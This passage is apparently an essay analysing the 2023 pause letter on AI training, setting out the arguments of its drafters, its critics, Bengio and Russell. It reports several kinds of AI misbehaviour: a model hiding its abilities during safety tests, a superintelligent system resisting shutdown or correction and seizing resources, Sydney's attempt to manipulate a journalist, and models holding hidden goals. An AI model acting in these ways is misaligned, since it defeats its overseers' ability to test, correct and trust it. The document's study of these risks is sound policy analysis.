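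The OECD's wording concerns how much risk is acceptable, while "beyond a reasonable doubt" concerns how confident somebody must be. A standard could combine the two: a developer might have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a system poses no unreasonable risk. That would be demanding, but it wouldn't require the system to be harmless. If the drafters meant "safe" in the everyday sense, they were asking for much more than their precedent requires.

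Some readers who took AI risk very seriously thought that no protocol could meet the standard in either form. The testing of GPT-4 shows why. Before the model's release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether it might pose an existential threat. Mowshowitz was glad of the test but called it a dress rehearsal. OpenAI released a substantially more capable version than the one the center had tested. The testers made some effort to get the model to act independently, but far less than he expected the public to make within a week of release. The plug-ins then changed what the model could do.

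He also identified a deeper problem. If GPT-4 had been dangerous enough to fail the test, it might have recognised the test and hidden its abilities. In that case, training it would already have been unsafe. This is a reason to put the safeguard before training, and it is an alignment reason because only a system with its own goals would have a motive to hide its abilities.

But a safeguard applied before training can't rely on examining the finished model. Developers would have to predict a new system's abilities from smaller models, and the drafters complain that such models are unpredictable.

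A partial answer is to test whether a model is capable of great damage, whatever its goals. Training could continue in steps as long as testers could establish that the model was too weak to do such damage. Eventually, though, a useful model will be capable enough to fail. Someone then has to show that it is aligned or that people can contain it, and nobody knew how to show that for a very capable system. Mowshowitz thought that laboratories could plausibly agree on protocols that made at least some difference, and that a much better test would still cost a tiny fraction as much as training. But he expected sufficient protocols to be very hard to design.

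The objection is awkward for signatories who agree with it. Laboratories might spend the six months writing protocols, announce that these were good enough and resume training. A signatory who then objected that no adequate protocol exists would have to explain why they had asked for one. They would again answer that the words "at least" allowed a longer pause. But that would mean they had wanted an indefinite ban, which the headline figure of six months concealed.

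### Aaronson's request for a coherent reason

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote his post while he was spending a year at OpenAI to work on the foundations of AI safety. He made clear that he spoke only for himself. He wasn't hostile to slowing down. He thought it far from absurd to treat AI with extreme caution after GPT-4, and he reported that many people inside OpenAI had discussed or even forcefully advocated going slower. A single major human tragedy caused by a generative model might have been enough to win him over. But before he joined the people calling for a pause, he had four questions for them:

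- Would their reasoning also have stopped the printing press, radio, airplanes or the internet?
- Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
- How would they ever know that it was safe to resume, or that pausing had become riskier than carrying on?
- Had they been mocking GPT as unimpressive until about a week before, and if so, how could it now be an existential danger?

He thought all of these were easy to answer for people who agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted all scaling shut down until somebody solved alignment. They could say that AI is unlike the printing press because it might become to us what we are to orangutans. They could say that six months is far too short but better than nothing, and that scaling will be safe once people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. They had never thought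 GPT-4 unimpressive, which is why it terrified them.

Aaronson found their position consistent but did not share it. He saw too many gaps in the story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with everyone dead, and he could as easily imagine GPT-5 helping to save the world from human stupidity. He was confused by people who signed the letter while still belittling GPT's abilities and dismissing predictions of an AI apocalypse. He would have been less confused if they had argued openly that governments should have paused the printing press to avert Europe's religious wars, and that we should have trusted those governments to do it well.

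By his argument, alignment difficulty seems to be the worry that best supports a halt. But that halt would end only with a scientific breakthrough, whereas the institute asked for six months. He also assumes that a signatory must either fear an uncontrollable AI or object to disruptive inventions in general, and a couple of the replies show other possibilities.

Damian answered the question about earlier inventions with a story about radio. He would not have paused radio as it actually developed. In his story, though, ten vacuum tubes together unexpectedly pick up signals from anywhere on Earth, and a month later a hundred tubes transcribe the thoughts of mammals, with some odd readings from humans. The inventors can't really explain why, but they go on to a thousand tubes, which transcribe everyone's thoughts. In that case he would recommend a pause. The story worries him because each increase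 in size brings a surprise that nobody understands. This worry is about opacity and doesn't depend on the radio having goals or on radio being bad for society.

One answer to why the letter asked for six months came from an academic friend of Aaronson's, who had signed it despite his long-standing scepticism of AI doom. The friend and his colleagues had started writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT, but OpenAI made the work obsolete a few months later by releasing GPT-4. They were now writing papers about GPT-4 and wondered whether GPT-5 would make those obsolete too. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough time to get papers into conferences, even if it might not save civilisation.

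If independent researchers need several months to examine a model and companies replace it sooner, outsiders will never finish assessing the model that people are using. This is perhaps the best justification for a pause of roughly that length, and it doesn't depend on whether alignment is hard.

Hans Holander, another commenter, offered a weaker answer to the question about mocking GPT. He passed on an argument he attributed to the AI researcher Gary Marcus, that chatbots are dangerous because they combine real ability with unreliability. Holander compared them to unreliable airplanes approved for mass travel. Aaronson replied that the frightening things people imagined, such as designing a virus or swaying an election, would all be pretty impressive. He is probably right about catastrophes, but a popular chatbot could give millions of people false medical advice without being impressive.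 Aaronson's post had already raised the difficulty for Holander's argument. If the trouble with GPT-4 is that it is too stupid, a smarter GPT-5 ought to be safer, other things being equal, and a pause would delay it.

### The burden of proof

Neither alignment difficulty nor the broader harms explain the whole demand. The remaining explanation is the burden of proof, which does not require alignment to be hard or catastrophe to be likely. Damian was not convinced that AI would kill everyone by default. He took a danger very seriously once the chance that it would kill him and his family within their natural lifetimes reached about one in ten thousand, and he thought AI was in that range. Nobody knew how to calculate the risk, which made it worse.

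Geoffrey Miller, a signatory, made a moral argument for the same standard in Stein-Perlman's thread. He objected that the AI industry in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, was imposing an existential risk on the other 96% without their informed consent or oversight. It is reasonable to expect someone who creates a risk for other people to show that it is acceptable, even if the risk turns out to be small.

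Only the burden of proof explains why the letter asked for protocols that cover any harm, independent auditors, and more confidence about systems with larger effects. It also partly explains why the threshold was set at GPT-4, since by late March the public was gaining experience with that model and nobody had any with its successor. Still, OpenAI had not shown that GPT-4 was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and applying the standard strictly would have taken it off the market. The drafters may have let it stay because asking for its removal would have lost them support.

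It is less clear why the proof should come before training. In Corey's comparison with drugs, the safeguard applies at release. A nuclear power plant is closer to what the institute wanted, because an accident can happen before the plant has sold any electricity. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risks from AI, relies on this kind of precedent and describes demonstrating safety as a precondition for high-risk undertakings. But AI belongs in the same class only if a model can be dangerous while it is still in the laboratory. A misaligned model might act against its developers there, or thieves might copy a well-behaved one and misuse it. The burden of proof therefore explains why the institute set such a strict standard, but explaining why the standard applies to training also requires a worry about alignment or misuse.

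Aaronson also asked when the pause would end. Damian suggested some modest conditions, such as pausing until people could tell whether continuing was creating an immediate danger, or until they could reliably predict what a new system would do. These conditions require a way to recognize danger rather than a guarantee of safety, and once they were met, he was willing to negotiate over how much risk to accept. The letter contains no such condition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that signatories of a later statement calling for a ban on superintelligence want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support.

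Mowshowitz worried most that the letter's standard was close to a ban in practice. He argued that no new technology with wide effects on society could ever meet a requirement that people be confident its effects will be positive, and he thought regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration already set the bar too high. He would have had the letter say that developers should build a powerful system only when they are certain that it can be contained and poses no existential risk to humanity, and should deploy it only with robust, published risk assessments.

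Under Mowshowitz's wording, existential risk determines what a company may build, and the company considers other harms when it wants to release the system. The letter's single standard would make a company settle questions about jobs and propaganda before it could train a model. Mowshowitz thought that people who believed GPT-5 was too dangerous to train should argue that directly instead of hiding behind a demand for proof that it wouldn't take our jobs.

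## What the organisers said they meant

Mowshowitz advised people to argue their real objection directly, assuming that some of the letter's backers had a stronger reason than the ones in the text. The organisers had plenty of chances to give one. The institute published its FAQ and its policy brief within three weeks of the letter's date, and its president, Max Tegmark, wrote an essay and gave several interviews that year.

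### Who chose the words

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter, according to the institute's FAQ of 31 March. They consulted AI experts such as Bengio and Russell, along with the unnamed heads of several AI-focused nongovernmental organisations. The staff did not explain who had changed what, so the extent of the consultation is unclear. Reporters tended to credit Tegmark personally. The headline of Albergotti (2023) was *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, but Albergotti wrote more cautiously in the article that Tegmark had helped lead the effort.

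The other signatories had no part in this. Struckman and Kupiec report that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. ("Weeks" is probably generous. The letter names GPT-4, which OpenAI released only about two weeks before the wide coverage, so either most invitations went out later than that or the drafters revised the text afterwards.)

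People who did not help draft the letter could sign it or decline, but they could not negotiate its wording. They could not have the question about propaganda added, even if disinformation was their only concern, or the question about nonhuman minds removed, even if they found it silly. Their motives could affect the wording only through the drafting staff's guess about what many people would sign. The text is therefore evidence of both what the staff believed and what they expected others to accept, and it is hard to tell these apart from the text alone.

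There is no direct evidence that the drafters broadened the list of worries to collect signatures. In the FAQ, the policy brief and Tegmark's interviews, nobody at the institute describes adding a harm, or leaving out an argument about alignment, for that purpose. Mowshowitz was confident that they did, but he was inferring it from the result. The drafters could have softened the text if early invitees refused to sign, but nobody at the institute mentions this either.

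Tegmark came closest to confirming this in September 2023, when he told Albergotti that there had been a great deal of pent-up anxiety about AI, which people were afraid to express in case others called them Luddite scaremongers. "My key goal with the pause letter was to legitimize this," he said. Someone with that goal would want a text that a wide range of respectable people could sign. But that would make breadth part of the letter's purpose, which is different from mentioning propaganda and jobs only to attract people who would otherwise not have signed.

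### What the staff answered in the FAQ

The staff gave their main reason in reply to the charge that the letter fuelled hype about AI. They wrote that many leading scientists think it is possible to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they described as AI competitive with humanity's best at almost any task. Many commercial laboratories have made this their goal. The staff knew of no natural law that would prevent it, so they worked on the assumption that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected. They conceded that they might be wrong, but said the implications for society would be "profound" if they were right.

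The staff did not explain what those implications were. Readers will think of machines that nobody can stop if they believe alignment is difficult, or of machines that can do every job if they worry about work. The staff left them to work out why "AGI may come soon" should lead to "stop training".

For readers who still thought AGI was hype, the staff argued instead that AI systems were growing more powerful and nobody knew their upper bound. Malicious people could use them to do harm, and ordinary consumers could be misled "or worse". Besides the drug-discovery model and the TaskRabbit trick, they cited a news report of a person who had died by suicide after a conversation with a GPT clone. That case is closer to harm from a dangerous consumer product, since it involved neither a malicious user nor a system seeking power.

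So the institute was willing to offer people who rejected its main premise another reason to support the same request. This is the most openly inclusive passage the staff wrote about the letter, but it is weak evidence about the drafting, because they were answering critics after the letter came out.

The staff answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether they were unconcerned about present harms. They listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage. They also cited the institute's record, which suggests that the concern was sincere. The institute had supported the EU's AI Act and its proposed liability directive, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons.

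Even so, the proposed pause was poorly suited to addressing present harms. The staff came close to admitting the reason when they wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" create these harms. If a small model can discriminate against job applicants, a limit on models larger than GPT-4 won't do much about discrimination.

The staff treated the race between companies more carefully. They noted that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged risks and called for regulation, and argued that a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve the pressure on each. They dismissed the fear that other countries would catch up, saying that the pause affected only the largest training runs and that six months was too short to catch up. They added that nobody wins by launching, "or even developing", extremely powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable systems.

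Those three words are the only place in the FAQ where the staff come close to explaining why the institute wanted to stop training rather than sales, and the explanation is about control. But the staff's answers never use the words "alignment", "extinction" or "existential", and a reader who knew the institute only from this page would probably think it had general worries about powerful technology.

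The staff did not expect six months to be long enough to finish the work. They mainly hoped that the companies would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. Governments also had to act, which would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause could "channel the political will" for this, and the staff thought the letter had already done so, because UNESCO had used it to urge member states to move faster on UNESCO's AI ethics principles.

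The institute's staff took their precedent from biology. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of possible hazards. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, leading scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and wrote rules for others. The staff credited those rules with huge progress in biotechnology. Nobody at Asilomar had to prove that every future experiment would be harmless. If the institute had something similar in mind, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" overstates what would have been a request for laboratory rules and a short list of forbidden experiments.

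### Which harms the policy brief addresses

The Future of Life Institute wrote its policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, to tell governments what to do whether or not the companies paused. In the introduction, the institute says that AI already spreads misinformation and amplifies discrimination, and that the "frantic rate of development" will make both much worse. It adds that more sophisticated systems could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, concentrate enormous power in a few unelected corporations, and help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply.

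The last danger the staff described was systems that pursue goals with negligible regard for human rights, human safety or, in the worst scenarios, "human existence". They wrote that these goals might be "either human- or self-assigned", which covers both misuse, where a system obeys a murderous operator, and misalignment, where it pursues goals nobody chose. As evidence, they cited a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts. Nearly half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, at the level of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

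Most of the brief's seven recommendations target harms that can happen while an AI system does what its operator wants:

- **Auditing and certification.** The staff's first example is a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic groups. Auditors would also test general-purpose systems for possible use as weapons and for unethical behaviour.
- **National AI agencies.** These would assess, for instance, whether a system built for biomedical research could create new pathogens, and would keep records of incidents such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition.
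- **Liability.** Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm to people, property and society, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- **Leaks.** Developers would have to mark their models so that they could trace and sue whoever leaked one. Meta had not been able to find out who leaked LLaMA.
- **AI-generated content.** Standards for showing where content came from would help against fraud, such as scams that imitate a relative's voice.

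The remaining two, limits on computing power and funding for safety research, are more closely connected to the fear of losing control. Under the first, a company would have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power, and chip makers would build in software to alert regulators to large, unauthorised training runs. Limits on computing power are the only recommendation that could stop a company from training a model. The staff wanted certification to come before deployment, which is the limit on release that critics had found missing from the letter.

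The staff named alignment in their recommendation on research funding, alongside robustness and interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs). They contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers working to make AI safe and aligned, which they described in a footnote as a likely lower bound. They asked governments to reserve at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratories for technical safety projects.

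This is a complaint that too few people work on the problem. It is compatible with the view that alignment is difficult, but also with the view that a few billion dollars and good engineers would solve it. The staff did not claim anywhere in the brief that current methods would fail on more capable systems.

The brief also makes "loyal", a quality the letter's drafters wanted in AI systems, look less like a synonym for alignment. In the brief, the staff worry about a system that secretly prefers a certain airline when a user asks it to book a flight, or that favours a diagnosis because the treatment uses more profitable drugs. Such a system perfectly obeys the company that built it but fails the customer. If the drafters meant "loyal" in this sense, they were concerned about conflicts of interest, which would remain even if developers could make AI do exactly what they intended.

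The staff again acknowledged that governments might not carry out all of this within six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. This argument is about the speed of government, and would apply to any technology that changed quickly enough, even one with no alignment problem.

### Tegmark's emphasis that April

Tegmark wrote very differently under his own name. Tegmark (2023) compared humanity's response to AI with a film in which people deny, mock and try to profit from an approaching asteroid, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in Time magazine on 25 April. The asteroid stands for "unaligned superintelligence", where superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

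Tegmark's argument begins with AGI, which would be able to do AI research. It could design better machines, which could then design even better ones, with fewer and fewer people involved. The time needed for each improvement might shrink from years to weeks or hours. A superintelligent system with almost any open-ended goal would then try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with nearly everything. It could harm people without hating them. Tegmark observed that humans drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it.

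He counted himself among the people working on ways to align superintelligence before it exists, or at least to control it. "So far, we've failed to develop a trustworthy plan," he wrote. He concluded that "we need more time" because AI was gaining power faster than regulations, strategies and alignment know-how were improving.

Here the institute's president, writing a month after the letter, gave the difficulty of alignment as a reason for delay. He mentioned the six-month pause a little later, in a passage about companies trapped in a race, where he complained that neither Altman nor Hassabis had agreed to it. He didn't quite say that the pause was meant to provide that time, but he asked for more time and regretted the pause's failure in the same essay, and it would be unreasonable not to connect the two.

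Tegmark's essay also covered the broader harms. He listed well over a dozen, including bias, surveillance, job displacement, cyberattacks and threats to democracy, and supported more attention to all of them. He called them "side effects" that could come before superintelligence, and argued that if unaligned superintelligence caused human extinction, "all other risks will stop mattering". The letter has no such ranking. Tegmark also complained that most people who take AGI seriously talk only about the other risks and avoid superintelligence, "the elephant in the room". The body of his institute's letter does not use the word either, though its questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control partly describe the idea.

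He was also less careful with evidence than his staff. He wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and linked to the survey that the brief cites. The brief's "nearly half of respondents" is more accurate, and the outcome respondents were asked about included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Tegmark gave an interview that spring to Lex Fridman, a podcaster and a colleague at MIT. According to a *Summary* that a listener named Madhav posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tegmark did not think that safety research was keeping pace with AI development, and he saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to make the necessary changes. He called the competition "a suicide race" rather than an arms race because an uncontrolled model would be bad for every country. Struckman and Kupiec add that he blamed Moloch, his name for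 the competitive pressure that pushes people towards outcomes nobody chose, which he took from a monster in an Allen Ginsberg poem.

Several of the research problems he discussed with Fridman are about alignment. He wanted AI models that could produce mathematical proofs about their own workings, so that people could check whether they were aligned. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a fairly simple and trustworthy program might be able to vet a far more capable system, and developers could throw away any system that failed. He also wanted ways to extract a model's working mechanisms from its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and to make AI hesitate and ask for feedback before it acts. Madhav thought the proposal for vetting systems was still too vague to be useful. But it shows how the same person could care about both alignment and the burden of proof, because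 if developers could one day prove that a system was aligned, it would be natural to ask them to do so before they went ahead.

The *Summary* also suggests that the letter's other concerns were sincere. Tegmark told Fridman that AI had begun to automate jobs people love, such as making art, and not just dull and dangerous ones. He said that societies have usually treated groups very badly once they no longer needed them, and recalled what happened to horses after cars arrived. The letter's question about automating "the fulfilling ones" and its concern that machines will "obsolete" us sound very much like these remarks.

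He did rank the harms in the interview. He described misinformation, harmful information and cyberattacks, the main targets of existing safety checks, as good problems to work on. But he thought them less important than either an advanced system with fully general capabilities or the damage that already-general systems could do to the economy. Of the letter's two questions about broader harms, he therefore seems to have cared much more about the one on jobs than the one on propaganda.

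He already held these convictions before March. Struckman and Kupiec quote a 2022 statement in which the Future of Life Institute attributed AI's existential risk to its competence, not to malevolence or consciousness, in almost the same wording that Tegmark used in Time. On 30 May, the institute's staff mentioned existential risk and the pause in the same sentence of *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), complaining that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

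### Later accounts of the letter's purpose

No leading company had paused by September, and Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted one, but that no company could stop alone. He considered the letter a success because it had made alarm about AI "socially acceptable", and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a coming summit in Britain. The Future of Life Institute took the same view, also in September, crediting the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk".

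If he meant this from the start, the details of the demand are weaker evidence of the reasons for it. Six months would be a poor estimate of how long alignment research needs, but asking for it might be a good way to start a public argument. However, people whose main request has failed have an obvious motive to say that they wanted something else. The FAQ partly supports him, because the staff were already writing in March about channelling political will, but they had also called a pause by the companies their central hope.

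In September, Tegmark told The Guardian that work on more powerful models should still stop until those models could meet agreed safety standards. "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause," he added. The letter's drafters had instead proposed that laboratories stop first and then write the protocols. The pause he described needed no fixed length, because each company would wait until its models met the standards.

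Tegmark compared this with drug approval when he spoke to Albergotti. Albergotti objected that a system has to be built before it can be tested, so the test might come too late. Tegmark replied that even research is heavily regulated when its subject is dangerous enough, such as an airborne bird flu that kills 90% of those who catch it. When Albergotti mentioned that laboratories leak anyway, Tegmark took it as a reason for stronger rules. The bird flu example gives a reason to put the safeguard before training, which the drug comparison does not, but only if AI is more like the virus than the drug.

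In another exchange, Albergotti asked whether liability would come too late. Tegmark agreed that it would for "human-extinction level things", but he expected many lesser disasters before then. He thought that making companies pay for those would create a culture of safety and slow development, leaving more time to prepare for the larger danger. Liability would be a remedy for people hurt by AI's broader, everyday harms, but Tegmark also saw it as a way to slow progress towards superintelligence. Other measures in the letter and the brief could also have had both purposes, so counting how many mention alignment probably understates how much the fear of losing control motivated them.

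On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre wrote that it had represented concern about "massive risks". He named an explosion of misinformation and impersonation, automation that would condemn millions to economic disempowerment, help for terrorists seeking biological or chemical weapons, and extreme concentration of power. He did not mention extinction, superintelligence or alignment. Apart from the weapons, his list is close to the one in the newsletter the institute sent out with the letter.

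He still cared about control, but saw it as something companies could choose by building different products. He saw no reason to believe that medicine, science and productivity needed "vastly more complex, powerful, opaque, and uncontrollable systems", and he wanted investment in narrower, controllable ones that solve particular problems. He thought even the careful companies kept experimenting until something was clearly dangerous, which he compared to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff.

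Aguirre wrote on the institute's website and addressed his closing appeal to lawmakers, while Tegmark wrote an opinion piece about extinction for Time. Their different audiences may explain much of the difference in emphasis. Aguirre also saw dangers beyond misinformation and job losses. The institute describes his later study *Control Inversion* as explaining why superintelligent AI agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

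## Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, consulted on the draft

The institute named only two outsiders it had consulted on the letter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's rough equivalent of the Nobel Prize, for his part in developing deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT. Russell is a professor at Berkeley who co-wrote one of the standard AI textbooks and wrote *Human Compatible*, which the drafters cite.

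Russell had worried about controlling AI for much longer than Bengio. In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, he described a decade of research on how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Bengio had known of the problem since at least 2019, when he read Russell's book before publication, but he had thought it would matter only in the distant future.

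At the end of May, Russell told CNN (2023) that he "wasn't involved in writing the open letter", and he gave only his own impression of the concern behind it. The institute's account could still be accurate, since he could have commented on a draft without writing any of it. But neither man's reasons are necessarily the drafters' reasons.

### Bengio's reasons for signing

Bengio explained his decision that April in a post on his website, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he was worried about systems that can trick a person into believing they are talking to another human, which is roughly what the Turing test measures.

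Bengio gave two reasons for signing the letter, both of them broader harms. People could misuse machines that pass for human to manipulate politics, and increasingly powerful tools could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He thought this concentration of power would endanger democracy, global security and competitive markets.

He also signed because AI had accelerated unexpectedly, and he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. ChatGPT had intensified commercial competition, and he feared that companies would rush to build giant systems and abandon the transparency and open science of the previous decade.

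Bengio answered the charge of alarmism by pointing out that the letter does not claim GPT-4 will become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he considered technically wrong. He saw a "very dangerous" and "likely" threat in the harm people could do with these tools and their successors, either from bad intentions or because they did not understand the consequences of their actions.

But Bengio also raised the alignment worry in the post. He wrote that there was "no guarantee" that nobody would develop dangerous autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals and values. He contrasted disinformation, which is easy to predict, with the longer-term risk of systems that do harm "despite the programmers' objectives", and wanted researchers to study both.

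So he was thinking about alignment when he wrote the post. But "no guarantee" means only that nobody can rule out such systems, which is much weaker than the claim that alignment is difficult. He also left this point out of his direct answer about why he signed.

He also distanced himself from "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future, and did not agree with much of what its supporters had written about existential risk. He thought long-term risks were important, but that people should weigh them by their probability, which becomes less certain the further ahead they look, and should not set aside more tangible harm to people alive today. When he considered whether fears about AI were science fiction, he answered with discrimination and with military drones that can kill, and did not defend the idea that an AI might escape control.

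Bengio may have understated his fears to reassure the public, but he sounded much the same at a press conference he held with the institute after the letter came out. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quotes him as saying that powerful tools "can also have negative uses" and that society was not ready for them.

### How Bengio's view changed

Bengio turned to alignment within weeks. On 7 May he published a post about the long-term risks of AI systems that did not yet exist. *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* preserves some of the original wording, in which he argued that an AI given a goal may create subgoals that differ from what people really want. His remedy was to build "AI Scientists", systems that propose theories but take no actions in the world and have no goals. People could benefit from such systems without solving the alignment problem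 at all. (He has since revised the post, so the version now on his website is not a safe guide to what he thought that May.)

He gave a fuller argument on 22 May. In outline, Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, reasoned as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so it should be possible to build machines with human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it could copy itself onto many machines and combine what all the copies learned.
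3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that does so.
4. Such a system could be catastrophically harmful unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

To illustrate the last step, Bengio imagined asking an AI to fix climate change. It might design a virus that kills much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions did not define harm clearly enough. He accepted that researchers may learn to align such systems before anyone builds them, but said that they had not learned yet, and that even a slight misalignment could matter a great deal when the AI is much more powerful than the people it affects. He added that over two decades of work on AI safety suggested that alignment was difficult.

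This is close to the claim that alignment is difficult, and it goes well beyond "no guarantee". But the scenario he considered simplest was misuse, in which a genocidal person deliberately builds a rogue AI once the recipe is available. He thought the ways a well-meaning developer might produce one were less well understood.

Bengio was uncomfortable with his own conclusions. In June, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

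*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay Bengio published after testifying to the Senate on 25 July, is the best evidence about the order of events. He recalled that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but by the time of the essay he was 90% confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

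Bengio wrote that his concern had grown gradually over the winter and spring. Explaining his decision to sign, he said he had realised that bad actors could one day exploit the knowledge of people and society in language models, with catastrophic results for democracy, public safety and national security. He then described reading more about AI safety and reaching a "critically important conclusion", that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

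This account is fairly persuasive because it doesn't suit the position he held when he wrote it. By then he was warning publicly about loss of control and could easily have given that as his reason for signing, but he named misuse first, as he had in April. However, he was recalling a gradual change and did not date its stages, so the essay may make their order seem clearer than it was.

In another 2023 interview, David Remnick of The New Yorker Radio Hour asked Bengio what had motivated the letter. Bengio answered that AI could disrupt democracies in the short term and that advances in the coming years could lead to loss of control. This is some evidence that loss of control was one of the original motives, but he may have been describing his view at the time of the interview. He used the present tense, "I believe", after months in which his beliefs had changed a good deal.

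Bengio has since moved further in the same direction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that unchecked AI agency poses significant risks to public safety and security, and propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a possible safer path.

Bengio's later work is good evidence that alignment is a serious concern among leading scientists, but poor evidence about why he supported a pause in March 2023. The institute consulted him before the letter came out. By his own account, he did the reading that convinced him of this position afterwards, and he signed a short statement on extinction risk that May.

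### Russell's argument about objectives

Russell's case for worrying about advanced AI starts from how researchers define intelligence. He told CNN that for most of the field's history, a system counted as intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives. People supplied a fixed objective, and the system found a way to achieve it. For example, a navigation app finds a short route to the airport because somebody asked for one.

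The definition doesn't address whether the objective is good. *Beyond Chat GPT, Russell on AI (2023)*, a blog post about a talk Russell gave in California, quotes him as saying that the drawback of this approach is that people have to specify the objectives and may get them wrong. If they do, a weak system will pursue the wrong objective badly, and somebody will probably notice and correct the mistake. A stronger system will pursue the same objective more effectively. Greater intelligence doesn't fix the objective, because this definition treats intelligence only as the ability to achieve it.

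The danger grows with capability because a sufficiently capable system could also interfere with attempts to fix the problem. Russell compared this to a chess match between humanity and a machine that has already thought of every countermeasure. Switching the system off or changing its objective would stop it from achieving what it was built to achieve, so it will have planned for those attempts.

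The argument depends on the assumption that developers will keep building machines that pursue fixed objectives. Russell wants them to build systems that are meant to help people get the future they want, but that start out not knowing what that future is. Such a system would have a reason to be cautious. Bengio's revised post, *AI Scientists*, describes Russell's proposal as having the AI estimate how uncertain it is about human preferences and avoid actions that might harm someone. But Russell said this would mean developing AI "all over again", including its theory and algorithms, and that the resulting products would have to compete in the marketplace.

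Russell applies the argument to language models by suggesting that they may pick up other goals while being trained to predict the next word, even though that objective sounds harmless. The people who wrote the training text had purposes, such as winning office, sounding authoritative or persuading somebody to marry them, and a model that shared those purposes might imitate the text better. He therefore told the World Economic Forum's podcast that it was "a reasonable assumption" that models acquire internal goals.

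Russell's example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that spent pages trying to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Roose said he would rather talk about baseball or buying a rake. Sydney gave him advice about rakes, then went back to declaring its love. Russell thought the natural explanation was that something in the conversation had activated a goal, though he allowed for others. Another possible explanation is that the model was continuing a dramatic conversation the way such conversations often go, without having a goal.

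Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who had studied GPT-4 closely, whether the model had internal goals. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

This exchange is evidence of opacity, but Bubeck did not say that GPT-4 had goals. For Russell, though, opacity and misalignment are closely connected. People can inspect an objective they wrote for mistakes, as researchers did with the boat-racing game, but they can't inspect a goal that a model may have picked up from its training text, or rule out that it has one. Business Today's *We haven't the faintest idea* (2023) quotes Russell making a similar admission about abilities, that nobody knew how GPT-4 could write a mathematical proof as a Shakespearean sonnet.

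### What Russell wanted from a pause

Russell published an article in The Guardian on 2 April about why he and others had signed the letter. According to *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he directs, he argued that companies had let loose systems with abilities exceeding human capacity, and that governments must step in if the companies refuse to see the risks.

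In Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), a radio interview broadcast on 7 April, Russell said that present systems posed real risks but not "apocalyptic" ones. He did not justify the pause mainly by the danger of misaligned superintelligence, although his research might lead one to expect it. Like the institute's staff, he mentioned a reported suicide after conversations with a chatbot. He said developers could not guarantee that this wouldn't happen again, because their models were enormous black boxes and their main method of correction amounted to saying "bad dog" or "good dog". OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 misbehaved 29% less than its predecessor, but Russell thought this was still a very long way from perfect.

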